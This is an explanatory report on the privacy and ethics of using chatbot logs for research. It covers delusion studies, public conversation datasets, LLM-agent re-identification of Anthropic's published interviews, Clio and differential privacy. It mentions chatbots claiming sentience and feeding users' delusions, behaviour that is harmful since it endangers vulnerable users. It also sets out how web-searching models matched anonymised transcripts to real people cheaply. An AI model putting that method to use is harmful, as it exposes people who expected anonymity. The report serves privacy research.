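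Relatives have a strong claim to find out what happened, and without them researchers would learn nothing about the worst outcomes. But a son who died may have confided in a chatbot because he didn't want his parents to know. His parents may also be suing the provider, or hoping to learn that they weren't to blame. A reasonable rule would be to follow any wish he expressed and otherwise use the log only for questions that logs from living people can't answer. Researchers should also avoid publishing quotations from it.

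The 2026 paper quotes users at length and summarises what happened to each participant. The quotations make the results much easier to understand. The researchers removed names, but some participants had already told their stories to journalists, so a reader might recognise them and learn things they had kept out of the press.

Reading the logs can also distress the researchers. Software reduces the amount they have to read, but careful de-identification increases it. Eight members of the team checked the *DelusionEval* passages by hand for identifying details the software had missed. They had training in research on human subjects. That training protects participants but doesn't necessarily prepare anyone to read about abuse and suicide for weeks. Teams doing this work should budget for counselling and let people stop.

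### Limited release and money from OpenAI

In their first paper, the researchers said they wouldn't release the logs in full. In August 2026 they made 725 short passages available to researchers who accept Stanford University's *DelusionEval Data Use Agreement* (2026). The agreement forbids recipients to identify participants, pass on the data or link it with other information in ways that could reveal who someone is. They also can't use the data for insurance, employment screening or law-enforcement profiling.

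This is a sensible compromise, although Stanford would struggle to detect a researcher who privately searched for a participant's name. The agreement requires users to destroy their copies if Stanford ends their access, but it doesn't specifically cover participants who withdraw.

Testing also exposes the passages to more companies. To see how Claude, Gemini and Grok would reply, the researchers had to send them conversations that mostly came from ChatGPT. The researchers had replaced real names with invented ones, but participants should still know, before they agree to take part, that other companies may receive their words.

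OpenAI gave the first study a gift and credits for using its models, and it supported *DelusionEval* through a grant programme on mental health and AI. Google also gave credits to the first study and supported *DelusionEval*. Neither study used logs supplied by OpenAI. The results are unflattering to OpenAI, which is some evidence that the funding didn't soften them. But a funder can still influence which studies happen, and a team that relies on free credits to process 391,562 messages may find it hard to continue without them.

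### The request for adverse-event data

Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised adverse-event data with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. In medicine, an adverse event is a harm that occurs during treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. If the same definition applied to chatbots, a company could report a user's breakdown without admitting responsibility for it.

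The request includes borderline cases, in which someone's use looked worrying but no harm followed. These would address the main weakness of the 19 logs, which all come from users who reported harm. If chatbots claimed to be sentient in 90% of the harmful cases and 85% of the borderline ones, such claims would be a poor warning sign of harm. If the second figure were 20%, they would deserve much more attention.

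Companies would struggle to find the right cases because they rarely know what happened to a user after a conversation ended. They would need reports from users, families or doctors as well as automatic detection, which produces false alarms. Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’* (2026) acknowledges that privacy concerns could hinder detection filters. Sharing the flagged conversations with outsiders would add to those concerns because, unlike the 19 participants or their relatives, the users wouldn't have volunteered.

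The request also assumes that companies can anonymise the data. The team's later experience with long passages suggests anonymisation won't work for the logs researchers most need, so the repository's controls would have to provide most of the protection.

Harrison Dupré's article on the study includes no response from any company. In June 2026 Eric Lin, a Stanford psychiatrist who worked on the study, still wished for more data transparency from the big providers. *DelusionEval* makes a more modest suggestion, that organisations with larger collections of logs apply its methods themselves. A provider could do this without showing anyone a private conversation, but outsiders would then depend on the provider's labels. They would need at least a human-checked sample to know whether the provider's software, like Stanford's, flagged twice as many messages as people did.

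## Published conversations and the re-identified Anthropic interviews

The Stanford team kept its longest chat passages private because it couldn't reliably remove identifying details. Other people have put whole conversations online for anyone to download. These are the easiest chat logs for a safety researcher to get, since they require no recruitment or payment. But nobody can take back a conversation once strangers have copied it, so users' protection depends on what they agreed to beforehand and how well the publisher has hidden their identities. In 2026 several teams tested how well identities were hidden in interviews that Anthropic had published with some details removed, and they matched a small share of the transcripts to likely participants.

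### How researchers built the open collections

The people whose conversations ended up in the best-known collections had agreed to quite different things.

| Collection | Where the conversations came from | What users had agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | A browser extension for sharing ChatGPT conversations | Sharing a conversation; researchers disagree about whether this covered a public dataset |
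| WildChat | A free chatbot | Sharing their data, in return for free use |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | A public site for trying out models | Terms of use that allowed publication |
| ShareChat | Public links from five chatbot services | Making a link, with no mention of research |

ShareGPT is the oldest of these datasets. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, studied a version with 50,496 conversations that people had shared between December 2022 and March 2023. They warn that users may not have expected the public to see their conversations. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) takes the opposite view, that people "willingly consented" to the collection by using the extension. The warning is more convincing, because ShareGPT became a dataset that other people use to train models, and someone who makes a link to show a colleague some code hasn't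 agreed to that use.

Software found possible personal identifiers in about 30,000 of those conversations. When Zhang, Yao and their team read 200 of them, they found details about other people as well as the users. They compared their work to research on leaked passwords, and argued that users who didn't know anyone was watching had probably censored themselves less. That makes ShareGPT more useful for research but the users' consent more doubtful. According to Tran and colleagues, ShareGPT was withdrawn because it contained social security numbers and other identifiers. The withdrawal couldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

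WildChat has the clearest consent of the four. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their data. According to *Trust No Bot* (2024), each conversation comes with the user's country and a hashed IP address, a code that hides the address but is always the same for that address. Researchers, and anyone trying to identify a user, can use the code to group that person's conversations.

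LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations with 25 models, collected through a site where visitors could try and compare the models. The conversations average only two turns. LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat are now mainly of historical interest, because providers have replaced most of the models in them. OpenAI got useful predictions from WildChat only by having new models answer the old messages.

In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected conversations from the products people actually use. They searched the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, for links that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made to share a conversation. This gave them 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025, about 72% of them from ChatGPT and fewer than 1,000 from Claude. The dataset preserves details that earlier collections lacked, such as the sources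 a chatbot cited. Grok cited posts on X about three times as often as Wikipedia.

Yan and colleagues argue that ShareChat avoids the observer effect because people decided to share their chats only after having them. This is an advantage over WildChat, but people also choose which chats to share. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. This may simply be because few people share their ugliest conversations. ShareChat is a poor place to look for crises for the same reason.

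### Is a public link consent to research?

In the summer of 2025, many ChatGPT users learned that Google could find their shared conversations. On 30 July, Fast Company reported that thousands of chats had appeared in search results. Search Engine Land points out that users had to choose a specific chat and, when creating a link to it, tick a box that let search engines list it. According to Fortune (2025), a disclaimer warned them that the chat could appear in search results.

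A researcher then scraped nearly 100,000 of the ChatGPT conversations, as Cox (2025) reported in *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. They included what seemed to be non-disclosure agreements, discussions of confidential contracts and questions about relationships. Others contained passport numbers and medical records.

OpenAI removed the option within days. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the option "introduced too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences*). If people misunderstood a checkbox with a warning beside it, a shared link without a warning is even weaker evidence that they wanted strangers to read the chat.

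Anyone who has a shared link can open it, but a user who posts one on Reddit invites strangers to read it, while a user who emails one to her sister doesn't. Researchers who find a link in a web archive can't tell from that alone how the user shared it. Yan and colleagues had approval from an ethics board and used software to remove names, phone numbers and other identifiers, but the board's acceptance of the risk doesn't mean the users accepted it.

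*Chatbot Confessions*, an analysis of 100,342 shared conversations from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini, found private or sensitive data in 8% of them. Of these, 49% contained identifiers of the user, 40% a location and 3% login data such as access tokens. An AI system detected the data and may have missed people who identified themselves less directly.

It seems reasonable for researchers to analyse conversations shared through public links and publish statistics about them. Republishing the text is harder to justify, because a user who regrets sharing a conversation can delete the link but not a republished copy. A newer collection, *sharetrawl*, handles this better by giving access only on request and accepting requests for removal. But it gathers links from web archives, code repositories, social media and public WeChat articles, and most people whose conversations it includes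 probably don't know they are in it, so they wouldn't know to request removal.

### What Anthropic published

On 4 December 2025, Anthropic released 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI at work. Claude conducted each 10-to-15-minute interview, following a plan it had drawn up with human researchers. Anthropic (2025) said it wanted to learn things it couldn't learn from its chat logs, such as what people do with Claude's answers afterwards.

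Anthropic used crowdsourcing platforms to recruit 1,000 participants from a general range of occupations, 125 from creative professions and 125 scientists. All of them agreed to have their transcripts published, and Anthropic redacted some details before publishing them.

The scientists were unusually exposed to re-identification. Claude asked each of them to describe a recent research project, from the first idea to the final output. If the project led to a paper, the same work is described publicly under the authors' names. Claude's follow-up questions also drew out more detail than some people gave at first. Answers that might be harmless separately could together identify a single project.

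Being identified could hurt participants even though the interviews were only about work. Tianshi Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, notes that some scientists doubted their own technical skills, criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that an employer or journal might not allow. Among the general group, 69% mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work. One fact-checker told Claude that they hid their way of working from everyone.

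### Four attempts to identify the participants

Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, began working on the scientists' interviews within a day of their release. She found 24 that mentioned at least one publication and used widely available AI models with web search to look for those publications. The models returned very high confidence for seven matches. Li then compared the methods, timelines and team members in each transcript and publication, and accepted six. Some of the matched publications were theses, which have a single author. Matching an interview to a paper with several authors only narrows the interviewee's identity to that group, unless other details point to one of them. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

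In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Their system named 11 people and gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers rejected two of the names because the transcript contradicted the person's academic record, which left nine. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used another model and confirmed six matches among the scientists.

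The largest attempt, by Wen and Li (2026) in *AGENTDOXX*, covered all 1,250 interviews. Their first pass produced a high-confidence candidate for 124 interviews (9.9%), but only 61 of these candidates were people. Another 60 were Anthropic's own dataset, and three were businesses. When the researchers repeated the search for the 60 interviews that had led to the dataset, they found a person for 11 of them.

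That left 72 possible identifications. Wen and Li ran each search up to four times and kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three runs, with high confidence in at least two. Forty-two passed. A second method, in which identification was never the stated aim, added one more, for a total of 43, or 3.4% of all the interviews.

| Study | Interviews tried | Matches accepted | How the researchers checked them |
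|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists | 6 | Compared each transcript with the publication |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists | 9 | Compared each transcript with the person's academic record |
| Ko and colleagues | The scientists' interviews | 6 | Looked for several matching details in public sources |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | Repeated the searches and reviewed the results |

None of the teams had a list of participants' names, and none reports asking a participant whether the match was right. A close match between a transcript and an obscure thesis is strong evidence, but repeated searches are weaker evidence because a model can make the same mistake four times. Wen and Li call the matches uncertain, and they don't publish them because a wrong match would expose somebody who never took part.

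The numbers in the table also can't be added together, because neither team published names and Ko and colleagues couldn't tell whether their six scientists were the same as Li's. The figure of 43 could be too low as well as too high, because Wen and Li used a small model for most of the work and a stronger one might have found more people. Wen and Li confirmed a higher share of scientists than of other workers, and only three people from the creative professions.

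### Tests on people whose names were known

To measure how often such matches are right, Lermen and colleagues used 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities were known because they had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then had their system try to identify each person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly. They point out that people who advertise their identity are easier to find than those who try to hide it.

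Wen and Li built a similar test from invented interviews. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves by name on Reddit and had a language model write an interview for each, based on public facts about the person. The five best set-ups identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Models without web search identified up to 28%, apparently from what they had learned in training. High-confidence answers from the six strongest set-ups with web search were correct 89% to 97% of the time, so an attacker could discard most wrong guesses without checking them.

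These people also led more public lives than most chatbot users. Professors were the easiest to identify and actors among the hardest, perhaps because a professor's research is distinctive while many actors share the same credits. The rates can't be used to estimate how many ordinary users a stranger could identify.

Ko and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by testing real ChatGPT logs from a group of at most 12 people. They masked names, email addresses and file paths in 30 conversations that touched on private matters, then gave all 30 to a model with web search. The model named one person, who was in the group. Since it could have named anyone on the internet, this is unlikely to be a lucky guess. It took a combination of workplace, research topic, rough location and the timing of events to identify the person, as no single clue was enough.

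One successful re-identification in a group of researchers isn't enough to estimate a rate for the public, but it shows that the problem extends beyond interviews about people's work. A donated history can contain hundreds of conversations, which gives someone trying to identify the donor far more details to combine.

### Anthropic's response

Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release. She suggested taking the dataset down, at least temporarily, then explaining the risk to participants and asking for their consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The company changed the dataset's description to make clear that consent covered the raw transcripts, and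 had done nothing further by 8 January 2026.

A spokesperson later made much the same argument in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026), adding that Anthropic follows "rigorous de-identification protocols" in research where people expect anonymity.

Anthropic has a point, because these participants gave much clearer consent than anyone in ShareGPT, and a company with permission to publish raw transcripts does no wrong by removing some details. But the script for the general group assured people that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, so they could reasonably have expected Anthropic to treat protecting their identities as more than a courtesy. To follow the advice to leave out identifying information, people also had to know which details would identify them, while Claude kept asking for more details.

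Anthropic has since used the tool to interview almost 81,000 people in 159 countries. For interviews from 23 March 2026 onwards, its terms allow it to publish de-identified responses and share data with selected researchers or journalists, subject to the choices people make during the session. Giving people a choice is an improvement, but the first release showed that de-identification is hard to guarantee. The terms also let Anthropic combine someone's answers with summaries of their Claude use.

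### Guessing traits from what remains

A model can also infer personal details about someone without identifying them. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) tested this on 1,057 of the donors from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The researchers removed every message that a model had flagged as an explicit self-description, such as "as a single mother". The same model then guessed each donor's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages, and the researchers compared its guesses with the donors' own information.

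They scored the guesses with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's guesses for a group that are right, and recall is the share of that group's members it finds. When the model guessed Pakistan it was right 98% of the time, but it recognised only 53% of the Pakistani users:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.98 × 0.53 / (0.98 + 0.53) ≈ 0.69

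A perfect score is 1. F1 is lower than the plain average of the two numbers (about 0.76 here), so a model can't get a high score by being careful and missing half the group. The overall scores average the groups according to their size:

| Trait | Language model | Simpler statistical model | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
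| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

For at least half the users, the model had settled on the right country after reading the first 5% of their messages. Some of these cases were easy, since a user who writes in Portuguese is probably from Brazil. It is also unclear how much the researchers removed from the messages. In their introduction, they mention software that took out names and places, but in their methods section they describe using it only to measure what people had disclosed. If place names remained, the country result is less surprising. For age, the language model was only slightly better than the simpler model.

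Many of the errors followed stereotypes. In a sample of the model's explanations, the researchers found that it tended to label people with technical questions as men, highly skilled programmers as Westerners, fluent English speakers as Americans and anyone with up-to-date interests as young. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men. It missed about a quarter of the Nigerian users and nearly half of the Pakistani ones, often placing them in the United States or Britain. It put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

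These mistakes don't protect people very well. If an advertiser takes a Pakistani programmer for an American, she is harder to find, but she may also see the wrong prices or miss a job advertisement. A safety researcher who used such guesses to compare how a chatbot treats men and women would count many of the women as men and might miss the difference she was looking for.

Guessing a person's traits doesn't by itself identify them. Even if the model correctly concludes that someone is a Nigerian woman aged 25 to 34, millions of people fit that description. Traits can identify someone when combined with other clues, such as an unusual job or the date of an operation. Google searches also reveal traits. For 212 of the Indian donors, they were slightly better than ChatGPT histories for guessing gender and religion, and worse for age and education.

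### What removing identifiers still protects against

De-identification prevents the simplest kinds of harm. Nobody can find a donor's chats by searching for her name online, and a thief can't use a passport number or access token that has been removed. It also helps protect donors from someone who opens a file out of curiosity but wouldn't bother to investigate. For most of the 1,250 Anthropic interviews, no match passed Wen and Li's checks, but redaction may not be the main reason, since many participants probably have little about their work online.

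Masking names is a weak defence against someone who investigates. Wen and Li tested it on 143 of their invented interviews, each of which at least one of 12 model set-ups had already identified. On average, the set-ups identified 75.1% of the original interviews and 62.0% after standard software had masked the names. Of the masked interviews, 85.3% were still identified by at least one set-up. The remaining clues were ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's role together with a project and a time period.

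Removing the phrases that earlier attacks had relied on worked better, cutting the average to 35.1% while changing only 2.64% of the text. Replacing true details with false ones did about as well (34.2%), but researchers could no longer trust the transcripts' contents. Neither method has been tested on long chat histories, where the same fact may come up in dozens of conversations.

Sometimes the risk of re-identification becomes clear only when someone reads the anonymised text. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, whose participants had consented to the sharing of anonymised dialogues, found that a career was harder to mask than an address. One person's dialogue still mentioned a promotion to assistant professor in 2018, a popular online course in 2020 and a senior job in industry from early 2023, which would be enough for any colleague to recognise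 them without using AI.

De-identification also leaves the sensitive content in place. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* found personal health data in 21.31% of conversations in the four-country histories after software had removed names and places. Researchers need much of that content, so they can't delete it all. But anyone who works out who wrote a history learns everything in it.

Removing identifiers is therefore worth doing before researchers share logs with colleagues who have promised not to identify anyone. It does not make years of someone's conversations safe for open download, and Zaman and Garimella recommend controlled access and binding agreements instead. Published transcripts can also become easier to identify over time. Li did not include the seventh scientist in her count because the project described in the interview was probably still under review, but anyone who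 kept the transcript can search again when the paper comes out.

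## OpenAI's research exchange and analysis inside the companies

Anthropic couldn't take its interviews back once other people had downloaded them. Providers can avoid this problem by analysing logs on their own servers and publishing only the results. The results can cover far more people than any donation study, and no private message leaves the company. But outside researchers have to trust the provider to ask the right questions and label the answers correctly. Anthropic and OpenAI have published statistics this way for some time, and in 2026 both let selected outsiders take part.

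### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic's main tool for analyzing conversations internally is Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool turns millions of conversations into a list of topics that staff can browse without reading any chats.

1. **Summarise.** Claude reads the conversation and answers a set question, such as what task the user wants help with. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details, so the answer might be "asking an employer for medical leave".
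2. **Group.** A second model turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then places a chosen number of centres among the summaries, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats this until the groups settle.
3. **Drop small groups.** Each group must contain a minimum number of conversations and of accounts, so one person with hundreds of similar chats can't form a group alone.
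4. **Label.** Claude reads a sample of summaries from the group, along with some from other groups for contrast, and writes a title and a short description.
5. **Check.** A model reads each description and removes any group that reveals private information. This includes details that point to a small community, such as a village of 100 people.

Clio then arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from broad headings such as writing assistance to narrow ones such as writing a dark comedy. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. In a test on 19,476 invented chats, Clio identified the right topic 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Real conversations are messier. Anthropic now estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but Clio puts each one in a single group.

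Because the groups emerge from the conversations, Clio can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic found and banned a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write spam for search engines, a pattern that no single conversation would have shown. To ban accounts, the company has to know which ones are in a group. Anthropic's help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, distinguishes research from safety work, in which staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Outside researchers get only the research analysis.

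### The usage figures that companies publish

Anthropic used Clio to build its Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude at work. The first, in February 2025, started with about a million conversations from seven days and kept only those about work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Claude matched them to tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. By September 2025 the Index also covered business use through Anthropic's API, which lets other companies build Claude into their own software, as The Decoder reported. The June 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) can show how use changes from hour to hour. It also includes a survey, because Anthropic can't tell from the logs whether people expect AI to change their jobs.

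OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) has the same title as the four-country study of donated histories. The OpenAI study sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly chosen conversations. Software removed personal details, and a model assigned each message to preset categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. Nobody on the team read any of the messages.

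The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. About 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something and 11% expressed views or feelings. Messages about relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of the total, which would be roughly 50 million a day at the June 2025 volume of about 2.6 billion daily messages.

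The team left out users who said they were under 18, people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their chats, deleted conversations and banned accounts. These exclusions protect people who have a good claim to protection, but they also remove many of the conversations that most worry safety researchers. Adam Raine was sixteen, so his messages would have been excluded if he had given OpenAI his real age. Researchers also can't see someone coming to depend on a chatbot over six months from a single message and the ten before it.

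To compare occupations, the team linked the usage of about 130,000 people to public information about their jobs in a data clean room, a system in which two parties can combine data without seeing each other's records. Six of the authors, and then the company supplying the job data, had to approve each query. Results had to cover at least 100 users, so a group of 99 anaesthetists would have appeared only within a broader category such as medical professionals.

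OpenAI now updates its public figures regularly. The October 2026 release, *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026), runs to September 2026 and covers topics, the purpose of messages, countries, age groups and users with typically masculine or feminine names. Anyone can download and reuse the data if they credit OpenAI (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *Download data and methodology*, 2026). A researcher can use Signals to see whether older people ask for more practical advice than younger ones, but the categories don't measure whether ChatGPT's advice harmed anyone.

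Figures from different companies are also hard to compare. Chatterji and colleagues contrast the share of ChatGPT messages about programming, 4.2%, with the share of work-related Claude conversations about it, 33%. The ChatGPT total includes messages about things like recipes and homework, while the Claude total excludes most such uses. Claude probably attracts more programmers, but these percentages can't show how large the difference is.

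### Counting users in crisis

OpenAI's most important figures for safety research are its 2025 estimates of the share of weekly users in crisis, about 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% for psychosis or mania. Estimates of rates this low are very sensitive to false alarms. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are in a suicidal crisis, and a detector finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag about 1,000, so over 40% of its flags would be mistakes.

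A company can correct for this if it knows how often its detector errs:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, that gives (0.235% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) ≈ 0.15%, the correct rate. But if the real false-alarm rate were 0.05%, the same number of flags would mean that about 0.21% of users were in crisis. For 1.2 billion users, the estimate would rise from 1.8 million people to nearly 2.5 million. An outsider checking OpenAI's figure therefore needs a good estimate of the detector's errors, which requires somebody to read a sample of the conversations.

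The crisis estimates are also based on weekly users, while the usage figures are based on messages. If someone tells ChatGPT once that she wants to die and spends the rest of the week asking about her tax return, she is counted as a user in crisis that week, but nearly all her messages are counted as ordinary use. A large number of users can therefore be in crisis even when the share of emotional messages is low.

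### Differential privacy and minimum group sizes

Clio's protection depends largely on models following instructions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran a copy of Clio on their own system with invented chats and found that private medical details can leak through its layers of protection. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers it was exploring better filters and tighter access. The researchers doubt this will be enough without a formal guarantee.

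Differential privacy is such a guarantee. It limits how much a published result can depend on any one person, whatever else a reader knows about her. A company computes the result with some randomness, and the method must satisfy this condition for every possible result:

probability with her data ≤ e^ε × probability without her data

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so including her can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely. Practical systems often allow a tiny probability, called δ, that the limit fails.

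Suppose a provider wants to publish how many users asked about a particular illness last month. Each user adds at most one to the count. The provider adds a random number drawn from the Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero that falls evenly on both sides. If the curve's scale is 1/ε, changing the count by one changes the probability of any published number by at most a factor of e^ε, the limit required.

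The standard deviation of this noise is √2/ε, or about 2.8 at ε = 0.5. An error of that size is negligible for a true count of 10,000 (about 0.03%) but large for a true count of 10 (28%). For the smaller count, the published figure would fall between 4 and 16 about 95% of the time, so a researcher couldn't tell whether the number of cases had doubled since the previous month.

A minimum group size alone can still expose what one person asked. Suppose that a provider publishes exact counts for any group of at least 100 users, and reports that 101 people in a town asked about addiction treatment. One woman closes her account, and the recalculated figure falls to 100. Anyone who knows that hers was the only change can tell that she asked about addiction treatment, even though the group met the minimum both times. The noise would hide a difference of one person.

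Anthropic accepts a similar weakness in its own releases. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The remaining conversation must have shown high frustration, even though Clio suppressed that category for being too small. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it exposes something about an identifiable person. That seems fair for frustration, but the disclosure would matter more if it revealed a diagnosis.

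The protection from differential privacy weakens with each figure a company publishes about the same people. If a user could appear in 20 categories and the company wanted to keep the total ε at 0.5, each count could use only 0.025, and the standard deviation of the noise would rise to about 57. The company must also limit what one person can contribute, because somebody who sends 3,000 messages could otherwise change a count of messages by 3,000.

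Tamkin and colleagues say they didn't use differential privacy because it is hard to apply to detailed written descriptions. Researchers at Google have since found a way to do it. In *URANIA*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) add noise when they form the groups and when they count their members. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the description from the most common keywords alone, so it never sees a conversation.

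This provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on how a model behaves, but it loses detail. If the list has no keyword for a new kind of harm, that harm can't appear in the description. The guarantee also covers each conversation separately, so it is much weaker for a person with hundreds of them. One of the Google researchers, Peter Kairouz, also worked on *CLIOPATRA*, and Google competes with Anthropic, though anyone can check the mathematics.

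OpenAI has also used differential privacy for Signals. A February 2026 copy of its method page describes how OpenAI added calibrated noise to the published figures. The current page leaves the details to a separate data dictionary. Noise would barely affect crisis estimates, because a standard deviation of 2.8 is small beside 1,500 people, and the detector's mistakes would matter far more. It would be a problem only if researchers wanted figures for small groups, such as people over 65 in Estonia.

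### OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange

Companies choose which questions their published statistics address, but in June 2026 OpenAI invited outside economists to propose their own. Each project in its Economic Research Exchange receives a $25,000 grant and $7,500 a month for a research assistant, according to OpenAI's request for proposals (2026), so a six-month project would get $70,000. The researchers also get approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement, and they or their assistant must do the analysis.

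On its application form, OpenAI asks how detailed the data must be, whether the project would link it to outside data, and how the design would protect privacy. This suggests that participants may get something more useful than the public Signals figures, but they won't get chat logs. In its request for proposals, OpenAI says it "will not under any circumstances be sharing conversation data", and gives this as an example of the limits a feasible project must respect.

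Researchers "retain independence in study design and analysis", but they must share interim findings with OpenAI and coordinate publication with it to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are normal conditions for using confidential data. "Appropriate context" is vague enough to cover a request to correct a misleading comparison or to soften an embarrassing result. The call doesn't cover what happens if the two sides disagree, and it isn't binding, so that depends on the contracts the researchers sign.

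All ten suggested questions are about economics, including hiring, small businesses, education and market competition. One, on household welfare, mentions caregiving and finding health care, so a proposal on how people use ChatGPT during a family illness might fit there. None is about whether the chatbot encourages delusions or how it responds to suicidal users. OpenAI says the list isn't exhaustive, but it judges proposals partly by their relevance to its economic team's priorities.

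Nearly 500 people or teams applied. OpenAI lists 14 projects in the first group, led by researchers including Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago, Edward Miguel of the University of California, Berkeley, and Antonin Bergeaud of HEC Paris. Daniel Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, described his project in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). He wants to find productive uses of AI that people in poorer countries have discovered themselves, and to learn whether weak internet connections or poor performance in local languages hold others back.

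Researchers can also get logs by working directly with an organisation that runs its own chatbot, and with its users, because the organisation has its own record of the conversations. In earlier work, Björkegren studied more than 40,000 messages from about 500 teachers in Sierra Leone who used a WhatsApp chatbot that the organisation Fab Inc had built on ChatGPT's technology. Researchers would learn about that chatbot and its users this way, but not about people who confide in ChatGPT at home.

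### Is there a similar route for safety research?

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside organizations design studies of Claude's logs, according to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). They were a Stanford laboratory that studies language technology, an Oxford laboratory that studies how people process information, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote the questions, Anthropic ran them through Clio, and the researchers received descriptions of groups of conversations and the size of each group.

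| | OpenAI's Exchange | Anthropic's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Economics | How people work with AI, their emotions and their productivity |
| Selection | 14 projects from nearly 500 applications | Three groups that Anthropic already knew |
| Data | Approved usage data, but no conversations | Group descriptions and counts |
| Who runs the analysis | The researchers or their assistant | Anthropic |
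| What the company may review | Accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context" | Accuracy, privacy, confidential information and anything that could help people misuse Claude |

Anthropic's agreements explicitly allow researchers to publish findings inconvenient for the company, which gives them firmer protection than OpenAI's public terms do. Anthropic also released the data that the researchers received. The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo. The Oxford group's early results link Claude's warmth to more positive users, but they can't show which causes the other.

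These subjects matter to safety, but none of the studies set out to measure how often Claude harms people. Clio would be a poor tool for that, and Anthropic warns against using its groups to make strong claims about how common harms are, partly because the instructions for describing groups lean slightly towards harmful behaviour. Ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreeing with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Claude will also find a problem in every conversation if the question calls for one.

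A minimum group size can hide rare harms. If something happens in 1 in 10,000 conversations, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 cases. With a minimum of 50, Clio would drop them or merge them into a larger group with a different label. Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results. In two weeks they identified none, but they linked one group to a well-known open-source project by its distinctive wording. Larger groups make such links less likely, and after the pilot Anthropic decided to raise its minimums substantially.

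Annamalai and colleagues think the audit assumed too weak an attacker, while Anthropic considers stronger attacks possible but impractical. If the company isn't cautious enough, a study may expose users who never knew about it, but too much caution keeps researchers from seeing rare cases. Anthropic sampled coding conversations only from people who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models, but it describes no such limit for ordinary Claude chats.

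In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use of ChatGPT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang et al., 2025) reports two connected studies. In one, researchers used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. In the other, nearly 1,000 people agreed to use ChatGPT for 28 days, and the researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation.

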